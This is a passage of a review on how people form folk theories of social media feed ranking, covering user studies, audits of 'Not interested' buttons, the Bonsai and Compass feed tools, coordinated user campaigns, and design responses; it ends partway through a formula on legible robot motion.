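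Rader and Gray (2015) asked Facebook users an open-ended question about whether their feeds showed every post their friends made. Users expressed a wide range of beliefs and guesses about causes. Rader and Gray point out that such beliefs can affect the whole system, because users act on them and the software learns from what users do. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, cite both 2015 studies as evidence that people learn about ranking more from everyday use and informal tests than from companies' explanations.

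In *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018) looked more closely at how people reach these beliefs. They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at a US university about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram, and asked how the platform decided who would see their posts. Participants then arranged cards naming possible factors, such as comments or time of posting, to show how they thought the platform worked.

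Most participants (89%) drew on what they had seen on the platform, and half combined this with what friends or the media had told them. One participant's brother liked cat pictures but also kept getting wrestling videos. The participant thought this was because the brother must once have liked a single post about the wrestler John Cena. Another participant thought Facebook must take the content of posts into account because each post had a button for seeing less like it.

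An exchange student from Singapore concluded that Instagram ignored location, because posts from her American friends didn't appear above those from friends at home. But she may have interacted more with her friends in Singapore, which could have outweighed any preference Instagram gives to nearby accounts. When several factors affect a feed at once, users can easily conclude that one of them has no effect when it does.

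DeVito and colleagues judged 61% of the theories flexible and 29% rigid, and couldn't classify the rest. One participant used three times as many factors after the interviewer offered more cards. That participant may have been open-minded, or people may tend to use the cards a researcher hands them. Those with rigid theories relied mostly on their own observations, which suggests that experience can make a theory more rigid as well as correct it.

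### What users know now

Most people now say they know that software selects what they see. In *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), from the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, 85% of internet users said they were aware of algorithms that tailor content online, up from 81% in 2023. We can't measure progress by comparing this with the 37.5% in Illinois, because Ofcom asked people whether they knew, which makes it easy to say yes, while Eslami and colleagues asked what would happen to Sarah's post.

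People can know that a feed is ranked without knowing how to change it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a survey in which 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "Not interested" button was meant to influence their recommendations.

In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people about the recommendation systems they used, including social media, shopping and streaming services, before showing them a new design.

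| What participants said | Number of 19 |
|---|---|
| Behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and searches drives recommendations | 16 |
| Feedback such as likes, dislikes and blocks can change them | 14 |
| Demographics drive recommendations | 10 |
| The people they are connected to drive recommendations | 5 |
| Systems eavesdrop on their chats with friends | 7 |
| They have limited control | 12 |
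| They manipulate their own clicks and likes to "train" the system | 9 |
| They avoid interacting so as to leave no traces | 4 |

These participants were younger and better informed than most users. Their average age was 28, 12 of them were students, and the researchers recruited them through referrals from one another. If people like these feel they have little control, a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason.

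Researchers have also listed the theories people hold. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* found ten theories among 40 Facebook users. Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, found eight among 20 Instagram users, including that the feed exploits people, that it shapes their opinions and that they can control it. These lists show how varied the beliefs are, but not which are true. Outsiders can check some of them against what is known about how feeds work, but can't settle others.

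### What the feed has noticed

People who believed in 2013 that Facebook showed every post from every friend were wrong. People who believe that feeds use clicks, viewing time and searches are right, since platforms say so. People who think location matters are also right, at least about TikTok. *WhichTok?* (2026), a comparison of tools for collecting TikTok data, cites a study that found location, language, likes and followed accounts all influence what appears on the For You page.

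People can't always rely on a platform's explanation of why they saw a particular post. *WhichTok?* cites Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), who argue that TikTok's explanations often have nothing to do with what the user did. The man who pressed "Why this video" under a clock video may therefore have received an explanation unrelated to his own activity.

The suspicion that phones listen to conversations is harder to judge. Seven of Wu and colleagues' 19 participants suspected eavesdropping on their "chats", which could include typed messages. In Ofcom's *Adults' Media Lives 2025* (2025), a long-running interview study, people suspected that their devices were listening in to target advertising. Neither study investigated whether the suspicion was true, and neither can show how common it is. Even if Wu and colleagues had chosen their participants at random, the true share of users who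 suspect eavesdropping could be anywhere from about one in six to three in five.

People who believe that their phones listen to them usually base this on a striking coincidence, which can have other causes. Bucher (2016), a study of how algorithms make people feel, describes Jessa and her boyfriend, who sleep on a leaking air mattress in New York and often talk about wanting a real one. He looks at mattresses on Amazon while she looks for apartments. If a mattress advert then appeared in Jessa's Facebook feed, she might well think her phone had overheard them. But an advertiser could have linked her to his browsing, which she may not know about.

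Some matches will also happen by chance. Suppose a user talks about 20 subjects a day and scrolls past 200 posts. That makes 4,000 subject-post pairs. If each pair has a one in 10,000 chance of matching, he will see a match about three times a week even if the feed uses no data about him. He will remember those matches and forget the other posts.

A better test than waiting for coincidences would be to write down 20 subjects he has never searched for, draw ten at random, and talk about those aloud near his phone for a week while alone, so that no friend looks them up. He would have to scroll past any posts on the 20 subjects at the same speed, because stopping to watch one would bring more. If the ten spoken subjects came up no more often than the other ten, his phone probably wasn't passing them on. Security researchers can check more directly by examining whether an app records sound and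 what data it sends.

The belief that apps listen through a phone's microphone can in principle be tested, but almost nobody who holds it has tested it. It is probably the wrong explanation for a single well-timed post, because other people's browsing, the user's own history and chance can all produce the same post. People are right, however, that feeds use information they never knowingly provided.

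### What the feed aims at

Many users think that feeds are designed to hold their attention. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants explained this gap by saying that they cared about quality but the algorithm prioritized engagement. The study excluded people without such a gap, and the participants may have blamed the software because that was more comfortable than blaming themselves.

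They were still roughly right about the software, although El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) note in *Bonsai* that some platforms now use measures of quality or users' survey answers as well as engagement.

Some of Wu and colleagues' participants thought that companies keep their systems opaque on purpose, to make money or to make the systems "seem intelligent". Companies do have a profit motive, but users can't tell from what appears on the screen whether a company withheld an explanation for that reason.

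Users can also mistake an effect of the feed for its aim. A user who sees one infuriating post after another may decide that the feed is meant to make him angry. But software that ranks posts by predicted comments will rank infuriating posts highly if people tend to comment on them, even if nobody at the company has set anger as a goal. The user may still be right about what the feed does, and he is probably right to predict that arguing in the comments will bring more of the same.

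The belief that a feed pushes a political agenda is the hardest to test from a single account. A user who sees many posts from one party can't tell from the screen whether staff promoted them, similar users watched them, or he lingered on a few himself. Researchers could compare many accounts that behave alike, but they would need the company's records to establish intent. Only a small minority of the users Maragh-Lloyd and colleagues studied held this belief, but that doesn't mean they were wrong about a particular platform.

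### Whether the feed responds

Of the 19 participants in Wu and colleagues' study, 14 recognised that their feedback could change recommendations and 12 felt they had limited control, so at least seven held both views. One participant explained that "understanding algorithm logic did not translate into feeling in control".

These views are compatible, because having some influence on a feed is different from steering it. Suppose the man with the clock videos watches 11 of them to the end, then presses "Not interested" on the twelfth. The software now has 11 signals that he likes clocks and one that he doesn't. If another clock video appears the next day, he may conclude that the button does nothing, although the platform may have counted the press and given it less weight than his viewing. Participants felt in control when an action produced an immediate, visible change, and frustrated when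 dismissed posts came back.

Platforms give users little help in telling these cases apart. Guo and Wei examined the mobile apps of six major platforms and recorded 210 labels, menus, settings and other cues that informed users about the platform's decisions. Of the 114 that dealt with recommendations or ranking, only 10 (9%) were visible where the post appeared, and eight (7%) gave users something they could check, such as a history or log. Only 9% of all 210 cues specified what a control would affect or for how long. Apps change often and differ between accounts, so these figures may not hold for every user or for later versions.

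People are right to believe that feeds respond to what they do, but the belief that feeds respond to what they mean is often wrong, because someone who watches a video to the end in disgust produces much the same viewing time as someone who enjoys it. Experiments are needed to show whether a particular button works, since a user who presses it can't know what the feed would have shown otherwise.

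Some people feel trapped by their past behaviour. A participant quoted in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) sometimes felt that the algorithm knew them "too well" and that there was "no way to change that" because it relied on their earlier interactions. That overstates the problem, since new behaviour also counts, but it may seem true for a while if the software gives a long history more weight than a few days of different choices.

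The four people in Wu and colleagues' study who avoided leaving traces seem to take the idea that the feed knows about them literally enough to act on it. Believing that the company keeps records would be reason enough to do this, even if they don't think the feed has a mind.

### What self-report can show

Interviews show how people reason, including theories that researchers wouldn't think to put in a questionnaire. Surveys show how common a belief is, if the sample is good and the question doesn't suggest the answer. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors describing the Facebook News Feed and Twitter, then used further surveys to group these metaphors into shared theories. A metaphor can reveal an attitude that someone wouldn't state outright, but it may also be just a vivid phrase.

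Self-report is weaker evidence of what people do than of what they believe. A user may say that he trains his feed but press "like" no differently from anyone else. Self-report is also weak evidence of whether a user's theory is true, and interviewers often avoid asking. DeVito and colleagues told participants that there were no wrong answers, which helped them speak freely but meant that their answers could not be scored for accuracy. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that research on folk theories focuses more on what the theories reveal about users' perceptions than on whether they are correct.

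### Does a folk theory have to be true?

DeVito and colleagues defend folk theories because people need them to be useful more than correct. One participant, a student from India who wanted friends at home to see his life in America, noticed that Instagram's search results seemed to depend on hashtags. He started using them and said his posts then got more attention from the people he wanted to reach. DeVito and colleagues call his theory, that hashtags were the main factor in who saw a post, "good enough" whether or not it was technically correct.

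Popowski and colleagues accept part of this argument. People can use a refrigerator's controls without understanding how it cools, so a mental model doesn't have to match the mechanism. But it does have to let them predict what would happen if they acted differently. The theory that a few odd videos can "poison" a feed meets that standard, but the microphone theory probably doesn't. Someone who leaves his phone in another room to stop unwanted adverts, but keeps searching for the same products, will still get the adverts.

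A theory can also help the person who holds it while harming someone else. Eslami and colleagues cite research on users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually appeared so often because they were popular with other users. Blocking the mothers did reduce the number of baby pictures, so the theory was useful, but the women lost part of their audience because of something the software had done.

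Drawing on a study of LGBTQ+ social media users, DeVito (2021) argues in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* that people must keep re-evaluating their theories about how feeds work because platforms keep changing. If Instagram gave hashtags less weight, for example, the student might see only that his posts were doing worse and blame his photographs.

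The defence works best when someone acts on a theory often and soon sees the result. It works badly when the theory explains another person's silence or when the result is invisible, as it was for the Facebook users who thought their friends had drifted away. Researchers could test how good a theory is by asking the man with the clock videos to predict what his feed will show next week if he watches ten bread-baking videos to the end, and then comparing his prediction with what appears.

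## Experiments and audits on feeds

Popowski and colleagues tested how well people can predict a feed's ranking when nobody tells them how it works. They preregistered their hypothesis and assigned 1,250 people in the United States to 25 ranking algorithms, about 50 to each.

Each participant studied a feed of political posts from Twitter, with the algorithm's highest-ranked posts at the top and its lowest-ranked posts at the bottom. Participants then practiced on pairs of new posts, predicting which one the algorithm would rank higher and finding out whether they were right. The final test used more pairs, without feedback. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

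### Which rankings people can predict

Popowski and colleagues expected people to do well only if an algorithm met three conditions:

- It is *available* if the idea behind it comes readily to mind when people look at the feed. "Most likes" does, because every post shows its likes. "Most odd digits in the like and view counts", which was one of the 25, does not.
- It is *compact* if people can hold it in mind as one idea. Likes, reposts and replies fit together as "engagement". Another of the 25 favoured either good or bad writing depending on how many likes a post had, and no single idea covers that.
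- It is *aligned* if the software applies the idea as the person would. This fails if the software makes many mistakes, or if people disagree about the idea itself, such as what counts as funny.

Five of the algorithms met all three conditions, and participants predicted them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 54% for the other 20. Even the hardest of the five to predict (79.6%) was easier than the easiest of the 20 (61.6%). The researchers found no evidence that meeting only one or two conditions helped.

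The software's complexity had little effect on how well people predicted its rankings. One of the five algorithms used a deep learning model to rank posts by toxicity. Another used a very simple program that counted commas, but people predicted its ranking little better than by guessing, because hardly anyone thinks of commas.

When participants couldn't find the rule, they usually fell back on popularity. Among those whose feed didn't use engagement, 44% thought it did. Participants whose theories were completely wrong averaged only 55% correct, but some wrong theories worked better. One participant always put the shorter post on top and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. Her theory would fail if short posts stopped doing well on that ratio, and she wouldn't know why.

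The study's feeds were in some ways easier to figure out than real ones. Participants saw the lowest-ranked posts, which users of a real feed never reach, and every post was about politics. But they had only about 20 minutes, while users of real feeds have months. The biggest difference is that none of the 25 algorithms was personalised. Popowski and colleagues suspect that "it picks what I like" may be an available and well-aligned idea, but didn't test this. They also expect many commercial feeds to fail on compactness, because these feeds mix engagement with other aims.

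### When more viewing means less satisfaction

People who say a feed "picks what I like" assume that people watch what they like. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why software that relies on this assumption can get its users' preferences wrong. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or he may wish someone would take the bowl away.

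Their model gives each user two sets of wants. His impulsive side reacts only to the video on the screen. His considered side compares the video with whatever else he could be doing, and the model counts its judgement as what he really wants. Four quantities determine how a session goes:

- *v* is the average value of a video to his considered side while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of spending the same time on something else.
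- *q* is the chance, after each video, that his considered side wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks his impulsive side, so that he goes on to the next one whatever he thinks of it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. At first the user wants to be there. This part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average, and he gains *v* − *W* from each. Then he has had enough, but he stays for as long as each video hooks him. That adds *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average, and each costs him *W*, because he gets nothing from it and could be doing something else. Adding up the two parts gives:

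videos watched = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

satisfaction = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose the man with the clock videos values an interesting video at 2 and the same time spent elsewhere at 1, and that *q* is 0.9. He wants to watch ten videos on average, which gives him a satisfaction of 10. The rest depends on how moreish the videos are:

| Chance that a video hooks him (*p*) | Videos watched per session | Satisfaction |
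|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (he stays away) | 0 |

As the videos become more moreish, he watches more of them and gets less out of them. In the last row, a session would last 29 videos and leave him at −9, so he doesn't open the app at all. A company that tracked only viewing time would see steady improvement until he quit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

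Suppose the company had found better videos instead, so that he wanted to watch 18 before he'd had enough, with *p* still at 0.5. He would again watch 19 videos, but his satisfaction would be 17 instead of 1. The company couldn't tell the two feeds apart by session length, even if it cared only about making him happy. This is the main difference from the usual complaint about advertising, which blames the company's motives.

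Videos that are hard to stop watching are not always bad for the viewer. If he also values them more than other videos, his viewing time and satisfaction can rise together for a while before they diverge.

The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. It also assumes that he can judge in advance whether a session will be worth it. Someone who opens the app out of habit might carry on at −9 for months without leaving, so the company wouldn't have even a loss of users to alert it. Some people would also object to the idea that only the considered side counts, since an evening of silly videos may be just what a tired person wants.

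### What Twitter users said they wanted

To compare what people engage with and what they say they want, researchers have to ask them about particular posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users to rate tweets in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which list each had come from.

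Participants said which emotions each tweet's author was expressing, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was and said whether it was hostile to the other side. The researchers then built a third list for each person from the tweets that person said they most wanted to see.

Compared with the chronological list, Twitter's ranking showed tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other side (0.24). If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet it picked would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Readers also felt worse about the opposing side after reading the tweets Twitter picked, though this effect was smaller (0.17).

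Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. This fits the model of inconsistent preferences, in which people respond to posts they wouldn't choose on reflection. The chronological list reflects whom each person chose to follow, so if people simply followed angry accounts, that list would contain as much anger as the ranked one.

Readers reported feeling happier with Twitter's ranking, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because companies test their rankings for whether users come back.

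The ranking based on what people said they wanted contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. But it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their own politics, so ranking posts by what people say they want can create a different problem.

The researchers built the third list after collecting the ratings, so they could not watch anyone use it. People may also describe their tastes more flatteringly to a researcher than to themselves, as the young Americans Kim and colleagues interviewed may have done. The experiment is therefore good evidence that engagement and stated wishes differ on political posts, but it can't settle which a feed should follow. It also tested Twitter's ranking as it was in early 2023, before X rebuilt it.

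### Does "Not interested" work?

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) tested the buttons that let YouTube users object to what the feed recommends. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that let them reject videos and recorded what YouTube recommended afterwards. In a randomised experiment, the researchers measured how well each of YouTube's controls prevented "bad recommendations", meaning videos similar to one that the volunteer had already rejected.

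| Control | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

If the man would otherwise have seen 100 more clock videos, he would still see about 89 after pressing "Not interested". One volunteer rejected a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week, and three months later YouTube was still recommending videos about people who had swallowed dangerous things.

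Mozilla's figures show a 43% reduction, which is not trivial, yet it concluded that people are right to feel that the buttons don't change their recommendations at all. Mozilla was also campaigning for YouTube to improve its controls. The volunteers cared enough about their recommendations to install the extension, so their experience may not be typical, although random assignment makes the comparison between the buttons more reliable.

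Many people don't know about YouTube's "Not interested" button, but those who do seem willing to use it. In a survey for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 83% of respondents who knew about the button and had received unwanted recommendations had pressed it.

#### Cloned accounts on TikTok

For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cloned TikTok accounts to compare the same feed with and without the button. They ran the mobile app on simulated phones, recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok as it watched videos, and sent the same data from new accounts, so the clones appeared to TikTok's software to have the same viewing history. They could then make each clone behave differently and compare the feeds.

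The researchers first trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos on the For You page, watching only those on its topic. The cooking and sports betting accounts each saw 89 videos on their topic out of the 200. An account that skipped everything saw 17 cooking videos and three on sports betting.

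The researchers then tried to undo the training, using clones of a cooking account. Some clones kept watching cooking videos, some skipped them, and some watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for the clones that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that used the button. The last figure was not significantly different from the share in the feed of an account with no history.

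At 4.75%, an account sees nine or ten cooking videos in 200, so about ten presses were enough to get this result. The accounts had also watched those videos before rejecting them, so pressing the button affected the feed more than watching did. The man with the clock videos pressed the button once, after watching 11 of them to the end, and may have given up too early.

In 15 longer runs across the three topics, the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten runs, and the two methods worked about equally well in the other five. The button is easy to miss, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video to find it.

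#### When the topic comes back

After showing disinterest for 200 videos, some accounts began watching their old topic again. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if such an account then saw significantly more of the topic than a matching account that was still rejecting it. Accounts that had skipped the videos relapsed in 11 of 15 runs, and accounts that had used the button relapsed in 5 of 15. Sports betting came back less often than cooking or fitness.

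Kaplan and colleagues present this as a weakness in users' control, and it is one for someone trying to stop watching betting videos. But the accounts had both stopped objecting to the videos and started watching them to the end again. A user who had regained an interest in cooking would want the feed to respond this way. The software can't distinguish a change of mind from a moment of weakness, which is also the problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The runs don't show whether a topic returns when the user does nothing to encourage it.

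#### Why the two audits disagree

"Not interested" prevented 11% of bad recommendations in Mozilla's study, while in Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok study it cut cooking videos by 84%. The studies covered different platforms and years, and Mozilla counted videos similar to a rejected one, while Kaplan and colleagues counted a whole topic. Persistence probably explains part of the gap too, because the TikTok accounts rejected every cooking video they saw and did nothing else that could affect their recommendations, whereas real people get distracted and also like, comment and follow.

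Kaplan and colleagues say that their results don't contradict users who found the button useless. Someone who expects one press to end a topic will be disappointed by a feed that still shows ten videos on that topic in 200, even if that is a large drop. Users need to know that the button takes repeated presses to work, and the button doesn't show this.

### Describing a feed in words

People can use buttons to reject only what has already appeared in their feed. *Bonsai*, a tool that El Malki and colleagues built for Bluesky, lets people describe the feed they want. Bluesky is a social network that allows outsiders to create feeds for its users.

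The user types a description, such as "new research on quantum computing, and European politics, but no outrage". A language model turns this into a list of sources and a set of rules about what to include or limit. The user can edit both. The model then scores every candidate post from 0 to 10 against the rules and drops those that score zero. The user chooses how much weight to give to relevance, recency and popularity. Clicks and likes have little effect on the result unless the user gives weight to popularity.

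Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Other people rated a sample of posts from these feeds against the users' written instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and said the tool should have excluded 7%.

Many participants said that Bonsai found posts they would otherwise have missed and removed ones they disliked. One could now read researchers' work without their political posts. Another enjoyed liking posts without worrying about how that would affect the feed.

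The improvement took effort, and participants disagreed about whether it was worth it. Four worked hard on their feeds and were glad they had. Five made few changes and thought more work wouldn't be worthwhile. For the other six, the first feed fell short, and they either stopped using it or started again with a different idea. One participant wanted more control but also "to continue to be lazy in my social media experience."

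Some preferences were hard to write down. One person couldn't describe their own sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that when other people had to live through it. Part of the appeal of a feed based on behaviour is that people never have to state such preferences.

All but one of the participants were academics, and there was no comparison group, so the trial is better evidence that people can build such feeds than that the feeds benefit them. Having a large language model score every post is also slow and expensive, and El Malki and colleagues don't expect a big platform to adopt their design as is. They think a cheaper mixture is more likely, in which language models help users set goals and simpler software does most of the ranking.

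### Correcting a feed while scrolling

People who have described what they want may not come back to update it. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built Compass, a browser extension that prompts users to update their preferences for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. Each preference has a title and is marked "See More" or "Avoid". If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass suggests a preference for avoiding them. When it can't determine whether a video fits a preference, it prompts the user for an answer and revises its description of the preference to match.

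Compass removes unwanted videos from a user's YouTube feed before they appear. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match a "See More" preference, it searches for matching ones in a background tab, then watches and likes them so that YouTube will recommend more. If that has too little effect, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed.

Compass's background activity is a strange solution, because software has to fake a person's behaviour to signal that person's preferences to other software. But some of Wu and colleagues' participants already did this by hand, and Compass automates it.

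In a ten-day trial, eight people used Compass and seven used a simpler version that made them open a separate page to write preferences and start the background activity themselves.

| Measure | Compass | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
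| Ease-of-use score (out of 100) | 84.1 | 83.2 |

The seven people with the simpler version made one change in total over ten days. One forgot that the tool existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". The two groups found their versions about equally easy to use, so the extra prompts don't seem to have been a burden. Compass users made most of their changes inside the feed, where a correction takes a second or two.

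Part of the improvement came from 107 videos that Compass added to the feed, so it doesn't measure only how well YouTube's software learned. The trial found no significant difference between the versions for "Avoid" preferences. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference could be due to chance.

Each group had only seven or eight people, so the trial could detect only large effects. The participants were mostly young people from a university whom the researchers had found through personal connections. They watched on computers in up to five half-hour sessions, were paid $80, and agreed not to use YouTube on the same account at other times. In ordinary use, a person's other viewing would keep shifting the feed back toward old habits. The trial also can't show whether people would tire of the prompts after a few months.

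### Users who act together

A like that Compass generates for one person can also affect what similar users see, and some people use this effect deliberately. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had interacted with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. Some users have organised campaigns to like and comment on work by marginalised authors that they believed the software was suppressing.

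Fedorova and colleagues used game theory to work out when this can succeed. In their model, the software records how much each user engages with each item and looks for patterns in these records. It can't learn every pattern, so it keeps only the strong ones. If a minority of users like things that nobody else does, the software may discard the patterns that reflect their tastes along with the noise and recommend popular items to them.

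For example, suppose 100 people each rate a popular book 1, and 16 other people each rate a niche book 1. The strength of a pattern is its singular value, a standard measure from matrix algebra. Here, that is the square root of the number of people who rated the book, so the popular book has a strength of 10 and the niche book a strength of 4. If the software discards everything below 5, it keeps no information about the 16 people's tastes and recommends the popular book to them.

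Now suppose 20 of the popular book's fans agree to rate the niche book 0.9 as well. This raises the strength of the weaker pattern to about 5.3, so the software keeps it and can recommend the niche book to the 16 people who want it. One helper acting alone would have raised the strength only to about 4.1, which is not enough. The 20 helpers still get the popular book because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book 1.2, the software would have classified them as its fans and recommended it to them too.

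The campaign must therefore be large enough to be noticed but restrained enough that its members don't worsen their own recommendations. If it meets both conditions, some users get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones.

The company gains too, although the users mean to protest against it. It now makes a larger number of accurate recommendations, and it also gets more engagement, since the 20 helpers have added 18 points of ratings to the original 116. Fedorova and colleagues conclude that a platform may have little reason to prevent such campaigns. By the same logic, it has little reason to fix the problem that causes them.

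The researchers also tried the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books from users' reading records. Then they altered the records so that 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books also showed an interest in ten little-known ones. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved greatly, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

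No real campaign is likely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The model assumes that members share information, coordinate how strongly they respond, and want to help. A group that organised mass negative reviews, or someone who controlled thousands of fake accounts, could use the same weakness against a minority's favourite books.

### What only the companies can test

The model of inconsistent preferences predicts that people may use a feed more and more before they abandon it. A trial that ends after ten or eleven days is too short to show this pattern, and an audit can't show it with accounts that never get bored. Researchers would need to follow the same people for months, record how satisfied they were, and keep some of them on a different ranking for comparison.

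Companies already run experiments on that scale. El Malki and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter experiment in which, as of November 2021, users kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. These figures explain why platforms prefer engagement ranking. But on their own they can't show whether users were better or worse off, since under the model time spent may not be a reliable measure of that.

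A small trial of an outsider's tool also can't reveal effects that would appear only if most people used it. Creators have no reason to change what they post while 15 people use Bonsai, but if millions did, creators would start writing posts to get high scores from its language model, just as they now add hashtags or ask for comments. If millions used Compass, much of the activity that YouTube's software learns from would be fake, and its recommendations might get worse for everyone.

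Audits also go out of date. Kaplan and colleagues measured TikTok's software over one period, and the company could change how much weight "Not Interested" carries without telling anyone. Researchers could repeat the test every few months with cloned accounts, but the method depends on getting past the app's security, and TikTok could block it with an update.

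## Design methods and rules that follow from the evidence

When people expect the wrong thing of a car or a feed, designers can respond in four ways. They can restore the cue people are missing, make the system behave as people already expect, correct the expectation with labels or teaching, or give people a way to make the system respond. Each method can help, but can also create new misreadings.

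### Four responses to a wrong expectation

Designers can restore some of the human cues that driverless cars and feeds lack. A pedestrian can't look for a driver's gaze in an empty car, but a light that turns towards her when the software detects her would replace part of it. The light misleads her if she thinks it means the car will stop, since a car can detect someone and still have the right to go first. On a feed, the missing cue is a friend's explanation of why he sent a video. A line under the video, such as "people who watched your last three videos also watched this", could provide an explanation instead. If the platform gives a plausible reason and not the real one, the user ends up with a false theory that seems to have the company's backing.

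**Matching behaviour to what people expect.** Pedestrians take a slowing car to be giving way, so a driverless car can slow early when it is giving way and avoid slowing near the kerb when it isn't. It will still mislead people when it has to slow for another reason, such as dropping off a passenger just before a crossing. A user who presses "Not interested" expects the subject to go away, and a platform could remove it after one press instead of ten. But a man who presses it because he is tired of clock auctions might then also lose the clock repair videos he enjoys.

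**Correcting the expectation.** A lamp that comes on only when software is driving can teach people to ignore gestures from whoever is in the front seat, but it misleads anyone who takes it as a promise that the car will stop. A feed could carry a notice such as "you are seeing 40 of your friends' 300 posts this week", which would have helped the Facebook users who thought their friends had gone quiet. A vaguer label such as "Selected for you" can do harm because it suggests that the software chose a video to suit the user, even if staff pushed it into thousands of feeds.

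**Giving people a way to make the system respond.** Paramedics behind a stopped driverless taxi need a phone number or button that reaches someone who can move it, not someone who can only file a report. A feed user can switch to a list of recent posts from accounts he follows, but if the app switches back without telling him, he judges those accounts by posts the software chose.

Whether designers should meet an expectation or correct it depends partly on how much time people have. A pedestrian has a couple of seconds and may never have seen this kind of car, so she can't learn a code. A feed user has months, so he can learn from a small correction repeated in the right place. The choice also depends on whether the system can meet the expectation nearly every time. Designers can make a car slow early whenever it gives way at a crossing, but they can't make a passenger's nod mean that the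 car will wait, so they have to correct that belief.

### Legible and predictable movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities of movement that people often confuse. Movement is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

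Moving predictably can conflict with showing the goal early. Suppose a robot's hand is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together. The predictable movement is a straight line, but for most of the way a straight line would suit either bottle. If the hand swings out to the right, an observer can tell sooner which bottle it is reaching for, although she wouldn't have expected that path.

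Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this into formulas. They assume that an observer expects a robot to reach its goal efficiently, and that she measures efficiency by some cost, such as the length of the path. Having watched part of a movement, she gives each possible goal *G* this probability:

*P*(*G* | movement so far) = *P*(*G*) × exp(−*C* − *N*) / (*Z* × exp(−*S*))

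- *P*(*G*) is how likely she thought the goal was before anything moved.
- *C* is the cost of the movement so far.
- *N* is the lowest cost at which the robot could still reach *G* from where it is now.
- *S* is the lowest cost at which it could have reached *G* from the start.
- exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.7, raised to the power *x*, so each extra unit of cost makes a goal about 2.7 times less likely.
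- *Z* is a scaling number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

*C* + *N* − *S* is the cost the robot would have wasted if it had been heading for *G*. The observer favours the goal that makes the movement look least wasteful. Because *C* is the same for every goal, it cancels out, and only the change from *S* to *N* matters. A goal becomes more probable when the movement lowers the cost of reaching it relative to the other goals.

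The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, *G\**, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ *P*(*G\** | movement up to *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

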